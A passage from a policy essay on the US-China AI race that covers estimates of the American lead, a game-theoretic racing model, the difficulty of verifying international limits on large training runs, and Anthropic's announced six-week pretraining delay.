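Comparisons of the models themselves give China's critics more reason to worry. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at 6–9 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the lead has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months.

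Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the lead in months. A six-month lead means that the best American models could do six months ago what the best Chinese models can do now. If the pace of progress doubled, the same difference in ability would amount to a lead of only three months.

People also disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Chhabra thinks that better cyber capabilities for six to nine months matter a great deal for national security. The Cipher Brief replies that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a short lead matters little on the battlefield. Both could be right, since an intelligence agency can use a hacking model at once, whereas an army has to retrain and re-equip.

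The comparison with the missile gap is weaker in two respects. In 1960 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was already ahead or soon would be, whereas all three of these estimates put the United States ahead. Khrushchev also exaggerated his strength, while eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that people in China's industry have been playing theirs down. That modesty may be calculated, since a company that hopes for looser export controls or more state money has reasons to look weak.

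### Overestimate or underestimate?

American intelligence overestimated Soviet missile strength during the missile gap, but it had underestimated the Soviet nuclear program before the 1949 bomb test, which came several years earlier than expected. Anyone who cites the missile gap as a reason for calm about AI has to explain why the present case is not like 1949.

The analysts of the 1940s had a warning that their estimate of Soviet uranium was too low, because it did not fit the calcium shipments. There is a similar mismatch today. Huawei makes a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Chinese companies may have more chips than outsiders have counted, use chips more efficiently, or owe much of their progress to distillation.

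These explanations lead to different predictions. Unseen chips need electricity and cooling, so evidence of them should eventually appear in images or sales records. If Chinese developers have better methods, they should do well even on tasks where they had no stronger model to learn from. If distillation is the main explanation, Chinese models should fall further behind on those tasks, and also when American companies make their models harder to copy. Only unseen chips would mean the satellite estimates are wrong, but better methods would mean the estimates matter less than they seem to.

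One sign of an overestimate during the missile gap was that the Soviets made fewer test flights than experts had forecast. The equivalent now is a forecast of Chinese success that fails to come true. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but the 2026 estimates still put the United States ahead. That is one forecast, and it missed by a modest margin. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third on a leading index of capability, behind two American models. This evidence fits a rival that is close behind much better than it fits either a Chinese lead or a rival too weak to be a threat.

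Estimates also depend on who makes them, as they did when each armed service produced the missile figures that suited it. Anthropic has reasons to favor both a long and a short estimate of the American lead, because a long lead supports its argument that American companies have time to be careful and a short one supports its argument for strict export controls.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

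It seems natural that better information about a rival would prevent panic. The racing model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which states trade safety for speed, shows when this is true. Each of two states begins with a capability *x*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, so any increase in safety costs an equal amount of performance. State 1 wins with probability

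e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is zero, each side is equally likely to win, and when it is very large, the better performer is certain to win. The winner then uses the technology and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the hostility between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

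The paper compares a race in which both states know both capabilities with one in which each knows only its own. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the race in which both capabilities are known is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. States that know neither capability are never more reckless than states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them.

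The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, shows why openness can be dangerous. If both sides know that the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes no risk. If the lead is 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50%, and if it is 0.09, the chance is 90%.

This suggests that the two kinds of public evidence about AI could have opposite effects on American companies. Satellite estimates show a wide gap in computing power, which might make the companies feel they have time to be careful, while test scores show a narrow gap between models, which might make them hurry.

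The paper's historical examples support its model less firmly than its mathematics does. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had, but the United States learned the number was small in 1961 and kept building. They also use the space race after Sputnik as an example of two close rivals taking more risks in public, but the worst result of the hurried American launch in December 1957 was embarrassment.

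The model also leaves out much of what makes AI hard to analyse. It assumes that capabilities are fixed, that neither state can copy the other, and that both know how decisive the race is. In its basic form, it also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the paper relaxes this last assumption, both sides take less care, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and more of its rival's. That version seems closer to AI, where even a company in third place can cause an accident.

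Related work studies how rivals might avoid a dangerous race. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares others in return.

### Could rivals agree not to train very large models?

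Vannevar Bush's 1952 proposal depended on the full test of a hydrogen bomb being both necessary and visible. The nearest equivalent in AI is a very large training run, especially the first stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in one run. The time a data centre would take to reach each limit can be calculated from Epoch AI's figures, assuming its chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed.

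| Most operations allowed in one run | Proposals | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 43 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 6 months | 13 days |

In satellite photographs, a prohibited training run looks much the same as a busy day of answering customers' questions, because the data centre's cooling fans run in both cases. Under the strictest limit, a large data centre could violate the agreement in the time between two consecutive photographs.

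Two of the proposals also limit how fast a group of chips may run, to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. Outsiders could check this limit more easily, because they can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling. Horinger's theoretical speed is about 1.6 × 10²⁰, so it would exceed both limits if they are based on Epoch AI's method of counting operations. Colossus 2 would exceed them by far more, and the United States would have to give up much more than China.

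Enforcing a limit on training runs would require evidence from inside the data centre. The operator could, for example, keep records of what the chips computed, and inspectors could check those records by repeating a random sample of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for methods that would protect each side's secrets and still work against a government determined to cheat. It covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Such methods might succeed, but they give up the main attraction of Bush's idea, which was that it needed no inspectors.

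A very large run is probably not necessary either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposes ways to check that known computers are not being used for such runs, concedes that better algorithms will probably make dangerous training possible with less and less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then a violator would need fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

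Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, or let it reason for longer when it answers. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the size of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to these methods. Developers can also use distillation to gain much of a stronger model's ability without a comparable training run.

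A violator could also divide the work among several data centres. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, call Google a master of training this way. The computers running at Horinger use about 170 megawatts and would fit in nine sites of 20 megawatts each. Sites that small are well below the size that Epoch AI finds easy to track.

A cheater would gain more than it would have under Bush's ban, because slow detection would delay the rival's response. If a forbidden training run stays secret for six months and the rival then needs three months to match it, the cheater's monopoly lasts nine months.

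These objections weaken a limit on training but do not make it worthless. A violator forced to use scattered sites and older methods would move more slowly, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* claims only that restricting large runs might improve safety somewhat. The two governments have at least begun to talk. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, wrote that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would probably continue their discussions of AI in Shenzhen that November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both the talks and the hotline fall far short of letting inspectors into data centres.

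### Anthropic's delay

One company has delayed training a model without an agreement to do so. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve later ones.

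Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with other companies, and its chips could be used for research or to serve customers while pretraining is on hold. One reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They are much better placed than anyone relying on satellite images to find out whether pretraining has stopped.

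Even a genuine delay may not slow progress much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the same model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up little of its lead, and the main benefit of the delay depends on how its staff use the time.

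Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any estimate of the lead over China, so the United States would probably need China's cooperation. A report that Fudan University describes similarly found that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause by laboratories in several countries, and that a joint pause would depend on effective verification.
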